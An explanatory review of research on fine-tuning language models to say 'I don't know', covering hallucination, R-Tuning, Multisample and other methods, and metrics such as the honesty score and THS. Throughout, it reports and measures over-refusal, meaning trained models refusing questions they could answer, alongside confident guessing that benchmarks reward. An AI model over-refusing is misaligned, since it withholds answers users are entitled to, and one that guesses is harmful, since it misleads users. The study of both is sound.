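# Teaching language models when to say "I don't know" with certainty-based training data

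## Refusing a question the model cannot answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer almost any factual question, whether or not their training supplied the fact. Developers can change this by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and including some that pair a question with the reply "I don't know". Choosing those questions is difficult because the model will keep giving false answers if there are too few, and will stop giving some correct answers if there are too many.

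Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the first author's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew the answer. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because the birthday is in the autumn.

A model can respond to such a question in three ways. It can give the right date, which blind guessing would achieve about once in 365 tries. It can give a wrong date, which researchers call a hallucination. Or it can refuse, which means replying "I don't know" or something equivalent because it lacks the answer. (Many papers call this abstention or rejection.) Refusal is the best available reply to the birthday question, and each of the three dates is a case of under-refusal, a wrong answer given when the model should have refused. Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which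 the model refuses a question it could have answered correctly. An example would be DeepSeek-V3 replying "I don't know" when asked for the capital of France. A fair score has to count both errors, because a model that refuses every question never gives a wrong answer but is useless.

Models guess partly because of how developers test them. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues imagine two otherwise identical models, one that refuses when unsure and one that guesses, and the one that guesses scores higher. They also show that some false answers are to be expected even before fine-tuning. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model trained only on that text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

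### Missing knowledge and harmful requests

Chatbots also refuse for safety reasons. A model may decline to explain how to break into a computer network even though it has the relevant facts. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish this safety-based refusal from knowledge-based refusal, and observe that researchers have mostly studied the two separately. Their matched questions show how similar the requests can look. Two questions may both ask how to find somebody's phone number, but the model has nothing to report if the person is fictional, and should decline regardless of what it knows if the person is real and the number is private.

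The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) further divides the grounds for refusal into three: the question may have no answer, the model's confidence in its response may be too low, or the request or response may conflict with human values. Training a model to refuse questions when it does not know the answer mainly concerns the second ground.

Research on safety and research on the limits of a model's knowledge both use the word "over-refusal". *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to the rejection of requests that look unsafe but are harmless. A standard example, used in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a running program written in the Python programming language. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for cases where a model declines to describe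 well-known people or things. The first kind of over-refusal happens because a harmless request resembles a dangerous one on the surface, while the second happens because the model has set the limits of its knowledge too narrowly. Experiments are needed to find out whether training for one kind of refusal disturbs the other. From here on, "over-refusal" always refers to the second kind.

### What it means for a model to know a fact

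Language models acquire most of their facts in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, the developer collects questions and pairs each with a target, the reply the model should give. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make each target more probable after its question. This procedure does not check whether the model could have produced the target before fine-tuning.

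Refusal training requires checking which questions the initial model (the model before refusal training) can answer, because one model may hold facts that another lacks. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) compared three models of seven to nine billion parameters on two collections of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Between any two models, the sets of questions they could answer overlapped by about 82% on TriviaQA and only 64% on Natural Questions. A list of questions that one model should refuse would therefore be wrong in many places for another.

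Even a single model can know an answer to varying degrees. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software may always take the most probable token, or it may draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which can produce different answers to the same question. Small changes in the prompt also alter the answers. To account for this, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, collected 170 answers to each question. They put ten different sets of worked examples before the question, and for each set they collected one answer by taking the most probable tokens and sixteen by random draws. They then sorted the questions into four grades.

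| Grade (share of questions) | Most probable answers | Example question and right answer | Answers from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known (24%) | Always right | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes |
| Maybe known (23%) | Sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
| Weakly known (17%) | Never right, though a random draw sometimes is | What is Scott McGrew's occupation? Journalist | Actor, film director, journalist, musician |
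| Unknown (36%) | Never right, and no random draw is either | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

The lowest grade does seem to identify questions the model cannot answer, since fine-tuned models in the later experiments answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly. But two fifths of all the questions fall in the middle grades, and that share depends a good deal on the method. Simhi and colleagues took only six answers per question and found that the model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on fewer than 6% of questions. They also used different questions and models, so the number of answers cannot be the whole explanation. Still, a model that is always right or always wrong on a question in six answers may not be in 170. In such studies, known and unknown questions are those that the initial model does or does not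 answer correctly by a stated threshold, which the researchers choose.

### How ordinary fine-tuning teaches guessing

Human writers or other models produce the targets in ordinary fine-tuning data, and some targets contain facts that the model had not learned before fine-tuning. For example, a target might give a little-known person's date of birth. The model cannot derive the date from what it has already learned, but it can learn to answer questions of this form with a specific date. Several researchers, including John Schulman in a 2023 talk, conjectured that such examples teach a model to make things up.

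Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They sampled twelve answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, and counted the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model. The first was trained on the true answer to every question. The second was trained on the true answer to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones. The third, a control, was trained on the same number of "I don't know" targets, assigned to questions at random.

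On familiar test questions, the first two approaches both gave mostly right answers. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers, while the model trained with refusals on unfamiliar questions refused more often. The control model had learned to refuse, but its replies did not vary with familiarity, so it had not learned when to refuse. This result is the basic argument for choosing refusal examples to suit the initial model.

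Kang and colleagues explain the pattern as a "blind guess". For a familiar question, the model can use associations it already has. For an unfamiliar question it has none, but training can still reduce its error by moving probability towards whatever replies the unfamiliar examples have in common. In a multiple-choice experiment, the correct letter for every unfamiliar training question was B or C. The fine-tuned model then split its probability between B and C on unfamiliar test questions, and still favoured the correct letter on familiar ones. The explanation covers wholly unfamiliar questions best. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, it explains less about partly familiar questions, which include many real ones.

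Gekhman and colleagues tested how learning unfamiliar facts affects what a model already knows. They fine-tuned a Google model, PaLM 2-S, on training sets of a fixed size and varied the share of unknown questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on facts it already knew fell once it had learned the new ones. A version trained entirely on unknown facts answered 95.6% of highly known test questions correctly when training stopped at the best point, but only 55.8% after fifty passes through the data. A version trained on highly known facts stayed above 98% throughout. Accuracy also fell on questions about relations that never appeared in training, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

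One remedy is to replace the answers the model doesn't know with "I don't know" in the training data. When this was tried on a training set in which half the answers were unknown to the model, accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and longer training no longer reduced it. However, the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, down from 43%. Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, but a drop of nearly seven points suggests that the model also refused questions it could have answered.

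They also found that training on maybe-known questions, with their true answers as targets, raised accuracy on similar test questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known ones. Fine-tuning can thus make a model's inconsistent answers more consistent. Training the model to refuse such questions would probably forfeit that improvement.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) explain the damage differently in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tracked its accuracy on other facts it already knew well. Accuracy first rose to 93% as the model got used to the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall when they left out the unknown facts.

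To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and trained the model on which country each one was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Training on a million name-like places lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, whereas a million codes lowered it by between 0 and 4. Names half-way between the two did intermediate harm. If the harm came simply from rewarding answers to unfamiliar questions, names and codes should have been equally damaging. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old facts about similar-looking things, so that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" makes the model more likely to place Milan there too. They reduced the loss to about 2 points by penalising the model for drifting away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, and it still learned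 nearly all the new facts.

This is strong evidence against guessing as the main cause of forgetting. It does not overturn the findings of Kang and colleagues, because the two studies measure different errors. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. They would not count a wrong answer about a birthday that the model never learned, which is the kind of error that the habit of answering causes.

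Evidence for the habit has also grown since 2024. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on longer responses and varied only how many of the factual claims in them the model could recall before fine-tuning. Each version's training data included 302 refusals. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the version trained on recallable claims refused 214 times, the version trained on claims beyond its recall refused 4 times, and the version trained on an even mixture refused 13 times. So a modest number of refusals in the training data can have almost no effect if the other examples train the model to make claims it cannot recall. The experiment used one small model, and the training responses differed somewhat in how many claims they contained, but neither point seems likely to explain so wide a gap.

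### Correctness and certainty

Deciding which questions should get a refusal as their target requires measuring the initial model's correctness or certainty. Correctness is how often, or with what probability, the model gives the right answer to a question, so measuring it requires an answer key. Certainty is how concentrated the model's own answers or probabilities are, which can be measured without a key. For example, we can see that the answers 3 July, 15 June and 1 January disagree without knowing when the man was born. Formulas for certainty vary, but all of them give higher scores when the answers agree or when one answer has a high probability.

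The two measures agree on the birthday question, where the model was both wrong and unsure, but they don't always agree. A model may have learned a common falsehood and repeat it every time. More surprisingly, it can be sure of a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and changed the text before them. The models then got between 3% and 14% of these questions wrong, even when the new text was an instruction to be accurate. Given one such instruction, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

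Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, measured how certain models were when they made this kind of mistake. They set the cut-off between sure and unsure where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as sure. These confidently wrong answers do not look like noise, because the same ones tended to recur when the surrounding text changed. For Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the overlap between two such settings was 28%, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Instruction-tuned models, which are fine-tuned to act as assistants, did worse. The base Mistral model assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about a fifth of its mistakes, while the instruction-tuned version assigned at least 0.9 to about a fifth of its mistakes.

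The same experiments also found many correct answers with low certainty. Their number depends partly on the cut-off, which Simhi and colleagues deliberately made strict to avoid overstating the number of confidently wrong answers. But the wavering between Belmopan and Punta Gorda shows the same phenomenon without any cut-off.

If a developer trains a model to refuse the questions it answered incorrectly, the refusals will cover its confident errors, but this requires an answer key. Training it to refuse the questions it was uncertain about does not require a key, but it will leave the confident errors in place and teach the model to refuse some questions it was answering correctly.

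## Refusal data built from right and wrong answers

Some developers decide in advance which questions a model should refuse, whatever the model knows. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers bank customers' questions from passages found by a search tool. Each of its 17,795 refusal examples pairs a customer's question with passages that are on the right topic but lack the answer, and the target response is "I don't know". The model may have learned what banks usually charge for repaying a mortgage early, but it should still refuse if the passages don't give this bank's terms.

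The developers tried different shares of refusal examples, from 10% to 30%, and settled on 22%. The 17,795 refusal examples are 18% of the 98,648 examples in the training data, and 22% of the number of other examples. Above 26%, the model refused too many questions that the passages answered. On 258 test questions, the finished model refused 12.0%, compared with 4.3% for the model they started from and 20.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

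A comparison of training schedules gives some idea of whether the models refused the right questions, which those rates don't show. The best version trained on general financial text first and then on bank conversations. It refused about 34 questions and was right to refuse about 19 of them (56%). A version that trained on all the data at once refused about 120 questions, 47 of them correctly. The test must therefore contain at least 47 or so questions that a model should refuse, and the best version failed to refuse more than half of them.

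A fixed rule makes sense for a bank because the right reply depends on the passages. When a model answers from memory, the developer has to test it first. The simplest test is to ask it questions and compare its answers with the correct ones.

### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, turned this test into a training method, which they named refusal-aware instruction tuning. The name now covers any supervised fine-tuning on questions of which some have a refusal as their target. Their procedure starts from an ordinary set of questions with true answers and has four steps:

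1. The initial model answers every training question once.
2. A program compares each answer with the key. An answer to an open question counts as right if its first few tokens contain the true answer. For a multiple-choice question, the program takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability.
3. The program puts the questions with right answers in one set and those with wrong answers in another.
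4. The developer writes a different kind of target for each set and fine-tunes the model on both.

Zhang and colleagues split the questions by whether the model answers them correctly, though they call the two sets "certain" and "uncertain". A question the model gets wrong with great confidence therefore goes into the "uncertain" set. One answer per question is also a crude test, since a question the model gets right only some of the time can end up in either set.

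In the main version of R-Tuning, every target begins with the true answer, even if the model got the question wrong. A fixed question then asks whether the model is sure, followed by "I am sure" if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it got it wrong. In use, the model answers first and then completes the sentence "I am ...". This version marks some answers as doubtful, and the developer can choose to hide them, but the model itself doesn't refuse to answer. It also still trains the model to give answers it did not know, a practice that Kang and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues linked to false answers.

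A variant, R-Tuning-R, is closer to what later researchers do. It keeps the true answer for questions the model got right and replaces the other answers with one of sixteen phrases, such as "The answer is unknown". Asked what field Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in (physics), a model with ordinary fine-tuning replied "Music", while the R-Tuning-R model said that it did not know. However, some of the phrases can be false where "I don't know" would be true. Asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, the model replied that "it is not known", but the answer is Miami.

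Zhang and colleagues preferred the main version because it makes use of all the true answers and lets them rank the model's answers by confidence. (They also built a version that needs no key, R-Tuning-U, which selects questions by certainty.)

The R-Tuning paper tested the method on three models that are now old and weak: OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. The questions came from ParaRel, which has short factual questions, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For each dataset, the models were trained on half of the topics, then tested on new questions from those topics (in-domain) and on questions from the other half (out-of-domain). The table gives average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Each cell lists the score for R-Tuning first, then the score for ordinary fine-tuning on the true answers.

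| Test questions | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, in-domain | 93.2 / 92.9 | 93.6 / 93.3 | 94.4 / 94.0 |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | 69.4 / 68.4 | 74.6 / 78.1 | 77.3 / 64.1 |
| MMLU, in-domain | 25.0 / 24.2 | 59.1 / 58.2 | 68.9 / 51.9 |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | 24.8 / 26.1 | 68.7 / 66.4 | 77.4 / 67.4 |

R-Tuning scored higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, but its lead on in-domain ParaRel questions was less than half a point. The large gains are all on LLaMA-13B. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works better on larger models. The gains could also be large because ordinary fine-tuning worked unusually badly on LLaMA-13B, which scored 14 points below the smaller LLaMA-7B on out-of-domain ParaRel questions.

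One of the two losses, OpenLLaMA-3B on out-of-domain MMLU questions, means little. Before training, that model got 21% to 25% of MMLU questions right, about what it would get by guessing among four options. Sorting its answers into right and wrong therefore mostly sorted them by luck, and training on the sorted answers could not teach it much. The loss for LLaMA-7B on out-of-domain ParaRel questions is harder to explain.

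Zhang and colleagues then trained each model on five collections together and reported that R-Tuning did better overall. Its averages were higher, though by only 0.2 points for LLaMA-7B. On individual collections, R-Tuning scored lower in six of eighteen comparisons, including by nearly 10 points on MMLU and by more than 10 on WiCE, where the model judges whether a text supports a claim. Its largest gains, of 10 to 16 points, were on HotpotQA, where the model answers questions about documents it is given.

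### Refusals of questions with and without answers

Zhang and colleagues did not report over-refusal, but it can be worked out from their figures for R-Tuning-R. Before training, LLaMA-7B got 37.8% of the in-domain ParaRel questions right. After training, it answered 44.1% of the questions. The initial model had been right on 72.2% of those, or 31.9% of all the questions. The trained model therefore refused 16% of the questions that the initial model had got right (5.9 of the 37.8 percentage points).

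The same calculation for all three models gives over-refusal rates of 12% to 17% on in-domain ParaRel questions and 37% to 49% on out-of-domain ones, so the problem was already large in 2023, at least on unfamiliar topics. On out-of-domain MMLU questions, LLaMA-7B refused 82% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. That figure exaggerates the harm, because the initial model scored only 31% and many of its correct answers must have been lucky guesses.

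What Zhang and colleagues did report is how often the models refused questions that have no answer. They used three collections:

- FalseQA has 2,365 questions with a false premise, such as a request for the reason why mice can catch cats.
- NEC has 2,078 questions about invented things, such as the lifespan of an animal called the Leogoteo.
- SelfAware has 1,032 questions that nobody can answer, for instance because they concern the future or a matter of taste.

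The main version of R-Tuning refused 87% to 99% of these questions, and R-Tuning-R refused 98% to nearly 100%. The initial models refused 2% to 28%, and the models with ordinary fine-tuning refused 1% to 35%, even though their prompts allowed them to refuse.

A model that refuses everything would score 100% on these tests, so the seemingly impressive results could reflect indiscriminate refusal. Zhang and colleagues did not rule this out by asking similar questions that have answers, although both datasets include them. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023), which introduced NEC, reports that the collection includes 2,072 control questions with the same wording but about real things. SelfAware has 2,337 answerable questions, which its creators picked for their similarity to the unanswerable ones.

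R-Tuning-R's refusals on ordinary questions are a reason to doubt that its models recognise unanswerable ones. After training on MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B refused 98% of the out-of-domain exam questions, all of which have answers. If such a model refused 98% or 99% of questions about imaginary animals, that wouldn't show that it recognised them as unanswerable. After training on ParaRel, the models were more selective and refused between 55% and 72% of the questions, so the method probably does teach them to recognise some unanswerable questions, but we can't tell how many without the controls.

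Becker and colleagues later tested their models on FalseQA, NEC and a third collection, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The model with the strongest tendency to refuse caught the most unanswerable questions, but the share of its refusals that were mistaken was also the highest of any model. A test without answerable questions would have shown only the first result. *Abstain-R1* (2026) still reports only the refusal rate on SelfAware's unanswerable questions. R-Tuning also remains in use. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies it to models that look up documents, citing its "broad adoption" as a reason.

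### Asking each question several times

A developer who samples several answers to each question can choose how many must be right for the question to count as known. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sampled ten answers from Llama 2 Chat 13B to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions and compared three ways of turning the share of right answers into training targets.

The simplest method sets a threshold for the number of right answers, and Yang and colleagues set it very low. If the model got at least one of its ten answers right, the training target was one of its own right answers. Otherwise, the target was an apology for not being able to answer.

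Another method uses the same threshold but adds the share of right answers to the target. For a question the model got right nine times out of ten, the target might begin "I'm about 90% confident". One version uses words instead of numbers, from "I'm really not sure about this" to "I'm absolutely certain".

The last method, Multisample, uses no threshold. All ten answers to a question become training examples, with a refusal replacing each wrong one. A question with nine right answers and one wrong answer therefore appears ten times, nine times with an answer as its target and once with a refusal. The model can learn the proportion of right answers from this mixture, even though it is never given the proportion directly.

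Yang and colleagues were among the first to measure over-refusal directly, by counting the questions that the initial model got right and the trained model refused. On TriviaQA, the model trained with the simple threshold refused 9.9% of the questions the initial model got right, compared with 10.7% for confidence in words and 15.9% for Multisample. Desirable refusals followed the same order, with the models refusing 48%, 59% and 68% of the questions they still could not answer correctly after training. Telling the initial model in its prompt that it could refuse worked worse than all three methods, since it refused 12.5% of the questions it could answer and only 34% of those it could not.

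Over-refusal was worse on some other questions. On a subset of Natural Questions, the model trained with Multisample refused 24.4% of the questions the initial model had answered correctly. Yang and colleagues also had the initial model write simple questions, and kept 1,000 that it answered correctly. The model still refused 8.0% of these after training with the threshold and 9.4% after training with Multisample.

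The steepest rise came from adding just 284 MMLU examples to the training data. Multisample then refused 45% of the MMLU questions that the initial model got right, up from 4%. Some of those right answers were no doubt lucky guesses, but the share of all MMLU questions that Multisample got right fell from 50% to 34%, so it lost a good deal of real knowledge too.

They also tested whether this training affects safety refusals. They gave the models 700 prompts meant to draw out harmful replies and had GPT-4o judge the replies. It found none unsafe before or after training. It rated 34 replies controversial before training, compared with 38 after training with confidence in words and 31 with Multisample. Learning to refuse unknown questions therefore did not make this model less safe. Ratings of its help with other tasks, such as writing and summarising, also hardly changed.

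Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, also took ten answers per question but counted a question as known only if all ten were right, the opposite extreme from Yang and colleagues' threshold. If nine answers were right, Yang and colleagues would train the model to answer the question, while Cheng and colleagues would train it to refuse. Both groups found that a higher threshold makes the trained model refuse more often, both when it should and when it should not.

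AI companies adopted repeated sampling soon afterwards. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a version that doesn't need an existing answer key. Llama 3 generates a factual question about a piece of text, answers it several times, and checks the answers against the text. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, it generates a refusal to use as the training target.

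Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) combines refusals based on the model's sampled answers with refusals fixed in advance. Before this training, Phi-4 almost never declined a question it couldn't answer, and would make up a name when asked for the 297th highest-ranked tennis player. The developers ran the model several times on each trivia question, then used the correct answer as the target where the model was usually right and a refusal where it was usually wrong. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the questions to make them unanswerable, and used a refusal as the target for all of them.

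### The loss of right answers

Cheng and colleagues give the fullest early account of this training's drawbacks. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on TriviaQA questions and tested it on 11,313 others, of which 45.05% counted as known under their strict threshold. To test whether refusal data must be specific to the model, they also trained it on data made from the answers of Mistral 7B and Baichuan2 7B. The table shows the results as percentages of all the test questions.

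| Source of the refusal data | Right answers | Unknown questions refused | Known questions refused | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat itself | 28.57 | 46.19 | 19.24 | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.35 | 50.65 | 27.68 | 3.31 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 8.85 | 53.07 | 36.37 | 1.71 |

When trained on its own data, the model refused 84% of the unknown questions, and 83% of the answers it gave were right. But it also refused 43% of the known questions, each of which it had previously answered correctly ten times in a row. When trained on Baichuan2's data, it refused 81% of the known questions. It may have become more cautious because Baichuan2's data were wrong for it, or because they contained more refusals.

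Over-refusal was milder in a larger model, Llama 2 70B Chat. After training on its own data, it refused known questions in 10.8% of all cases. But Cheng and colleagues had to choose this version carefully, because the version that best fitted their validation data tended to refuse many known questions.

They then tried to recover the lost answers with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make one more probable and the other less. The pairs favoured a right answer over a refusal for known questions, and a refusal over a wrong answer for unknown ones. Right answers on TriviaQA rose from 28.57% to 39.30%, while refusals of unknown questions fell from 46.19% to 38.59%, a small net gain. On Natural Questions, which was not used in training, right answers also rose, but correct refusals fell by more. The training seems to have made the model more likely to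 answer in general, and only partly better at recognising when it should.

Phi-4's developers used similar pairs but did not sort the questions into known and unknown. If the model sometimes got a question right, they favoured the right answer over a refusal. If it sometimes got the question wrong, they favoured a refusal over the wrong answer. A question with mixed results produced both pairs, which together rank a right answer first, a refusal second and a wrong answer last.

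The supervised fine-tuning results prompted the most later work. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites them as evidence that choosing refusal examples by whether the model answered correctly causes over-refusal. According to the paper, accuracy fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions.

The conclusion is sound, but the figures do not measure a fall in accuracy. In Cheng and colleagues' paper, 45.05% and 24.65% are the shares of test questions that the initial model got right in all ten attempts. The lower figures are the shares the trained model got right in a single attempt. The initial model would also have got many of the other questions right in a single attempt, so its accuracy was higher than 45.05%. Yang and colleagues measured 69.07% for the same model on a slightly smaller set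 of TriviaQA questions.

The initial model hardly ever refused, so if it got 69% of the questions right, it got about 31% wrong. Training reduced the wrong answers to 6%, so for every hundred questions the model avoided about 25 errors but lost about 40 right answers. This estimate is rough because the two groups graded answers differently, but the loss is clearly much greater than the 16 points that Zhu and colleagues cite. Known questions account for about 19 of the 40 lost answers. Most of the others came from questions that the strict threshold had marked for refusal, including some that the model had got right nine times out of ten.

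## Measuring over-refusal and under-refusal

The training that Cheng and colleagues tested removed many wrong answers but also many right ones. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal, which no experiment of this kind can settle. Researchers still need a single score to rank training methods, and they have proposed many. Each score sets a penalty for a wrong answer relative to a refusal, though few of the papers state it. One can work out the penalty by finding how likely an answer must be to be right before giving it raises the expected score.

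### Comparing a model before and after training

Yang and colleagues compare the initial and trained models question by question. Suppose an initial model answers all 100 test questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Two developers then train it to refuse, producing models X and Y. Each cell of the table gives the number of questions for X, then for Y.

| Initial model | Trained model right | Trained model wrong | Trained model refuses |
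|---|---|---|---|
| Right (60) | 48 / 55 | 2 / 2 | 10 / 3 |
| Wrong (40) | 2 / 3 | 8 / 23 | 30 / 14 |
| All (100) | 50 / 58 | 10 / 25 | 40 / 17 |

The over-refusals are in the top right cell. X refuses 10 of the 60 questions that the initial model got right, and Y refuses 3. The under-refusals are in the middle column, mostly in the lower row, where X gives 8 wrong answers and Y gives 23.

Both trained models also give wrong answers to two questions that the initial model got right. Yang and colleagues attribute such errors to forgetting during training, though the cause makes no difference to a user who believes the answer. They leave these errors out of their measures of refusal and suggest measuring them through accuracy instead.

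The counts also depend on how a program sorts the replies. If a model says "I'm not familiar with French geography, but the capital is Paris", Yang and colleagues count the reply as a refusal because of its opening words, but as correct when they calculate accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also look for refusal phrases, but they don't check the rest of a reply that contains one. A model that apologises before giving right answers will therefore look less accurate than it is in their experiments.

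### Scores that ignore refused questions

The simplest score is accuracy on the questions the model answers. Zhang and colleagues used this score for models that either answer or refuse. X scores 83% (50 of 60 correct) and Y scores 70% (58 of 83).

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, explain the problem with measuring accuracy only on answered questions. Suppose a model answers 2,500 questions and gets 70% right. After training, it answers ten of them, gets seven right and refuses the other 2,490. Its accuracy on answered questions is still 70%, although it now gives 1,743 fewer right answers.

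A model's accuracy on the questions it answers will probably rise if it answers only the ten it is surest about. Answering one more question helps only if the model's chance of being right is higher than its accuracy so far. X, with an accuracy of 83%, would therefore have to refuse any question it has less than an 83% chance of getting right. But those refusals would raise its accuracy, and with it the threshold for answering the remaining questions. A model that kept applying this rule would end up answering only the question it was surest of.

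Average precision, the main score in the R-Tuning paper, avoids this problem by requiring an answer to every question. The researchers sort the answers from most to least confident. Confidence combines the probability of the answer with that of the words "I am sure". At each right answer in the list, they calculate the share of answers so far that are right. Average precision is the mean of these shares. With three right answers and one wrong one, the score is 1 if the wrong answer comes last and 0.64 if it comes first.

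How much a wrong answer lowers average precision depends entirely on where it falls in the confidence ranking. A wrong answer ranked below every right answer doesn't lower it at all. Average precision can therefore show whether a model has the information it needs to refuse well, but not whether it refuses at a sensible point, because the score doesn't change if the model becomes less confident about every answer and their order stays the same. The score also rises with accuracy, since average precision is close to the share of right answers when the order is random.

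### The honesty score

Yang and colleagues measure the two errors separately and then combine them. Their prudence score measures how often the trained model refuses when it should. It is the share of questions the trained model refuses out of those that neither it nor the initial model answers correctly. For X that is 30 of 38, or 79%. The over-conservativeness score is the share the trained model refuses out of the questions that the initial model answered correctly, which for X is 10 of 60, or 17%. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness, which is 0.81 for X and 0.66 for Y.

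A model that refuses everything has perfect prudence but the worst possible over-conservativeness, so its honesty score is 0.5. The initial model in the example, which refuses nothing, gets the same score. This makes the honesty score a clear improvement on accuracy measured only over answered questions.

Zhu and colleagues object that the score relies on a list of known questions made before training, but training changes what the model knows. They illustrate the problem with four hypothetical models, all trained from a model that answered 50 of 100 questions correctly and 50 incorrectly. The last column gives their own measure, the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS).

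| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Honesty score | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.800 | 0.10 |
| M2 | 30 | 15 | 55 | 0.794 | 0.15 |
| M3 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| M4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

M2 is better than M1, since it gives as many right answers and fewer wrong ones, but its honesty score is slightly lower because it refuses 15 of the questions that the initial model got right, while M1 refuses 10. M2 makes up for this by correctly answering five questions that the initial model got wrong, but the honesty score drops those questions from the prudence calculation instead of crediting the new right answers. For the same reason, the score cannot distinguish M3, which refuses every question it used to get wrong, from M4, which has learned all the answers. Average precision cannot distinguish them either, because neither model ranks a wrong answer above a right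 one.

The objection is fair, but the first two scores differ by only 0.006, and M4 is hardly a realistic result of refusal training. The fixed list also shows what users have lost compared with the model they had before, though it doesn't show whether the trained model could still have answered a question it refused.

### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

THS uses only totals, so it does not need a fixed list of known questions. C₁ and W₁ are the shares of questions that the initial model gets right and wrong, and C₂ and W₂ are the same shares for the trained model.

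Zhu and colleagues plot each model as a point on a graph, with right answers along one axis and wrong answers along the other, and draw a line from the origin through the initial model. If a model refuses questions at random, it loses right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so it moves along this line towards the origin and scores 0. If it loses wrong answers faster than right ones, it falls below the line and scores above 0. The score is the area of the triangle between the origin and the two models, divided by the area that a perfect model would give. In symbols, this simplifies to:

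THS = C₂ − (C₁ / W₁) × W₂

A right answer therefore earns one point, a refusal earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses C₁/W₁ points. In the example, the initial model got 60 right and 40 wrong, so the penalty is 1.5 points. X scores 50 − 1.5 × 10 = 35, and Y scores 58 − 1.5 × 25 = 20.5.

Under this formula, a model should answer when its chance of being right, p, is above C₁/(C₁ + W₁). Answering gains p points on average and loses (1 − p) × C₁/W₁, and the gain is larger above that threshold. If the initial model always answers, the threshold equals its accuracy.

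The penalty for an error therefore varies widely between experiments. LLaMA3-8B initially got 66.8% of its MMLU exam questions right and 33.1% wrong, so a wrong answer loses about two points, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 67%. LLaMA2-7B got 29.3% of Natural Questions right and 70.7% wrong, so a wrong answer loses 0.41 points and the threshold is 29%. The penalty is nearly five times as large in the first test as in the second, for reasons unrelated to the harm an error does.

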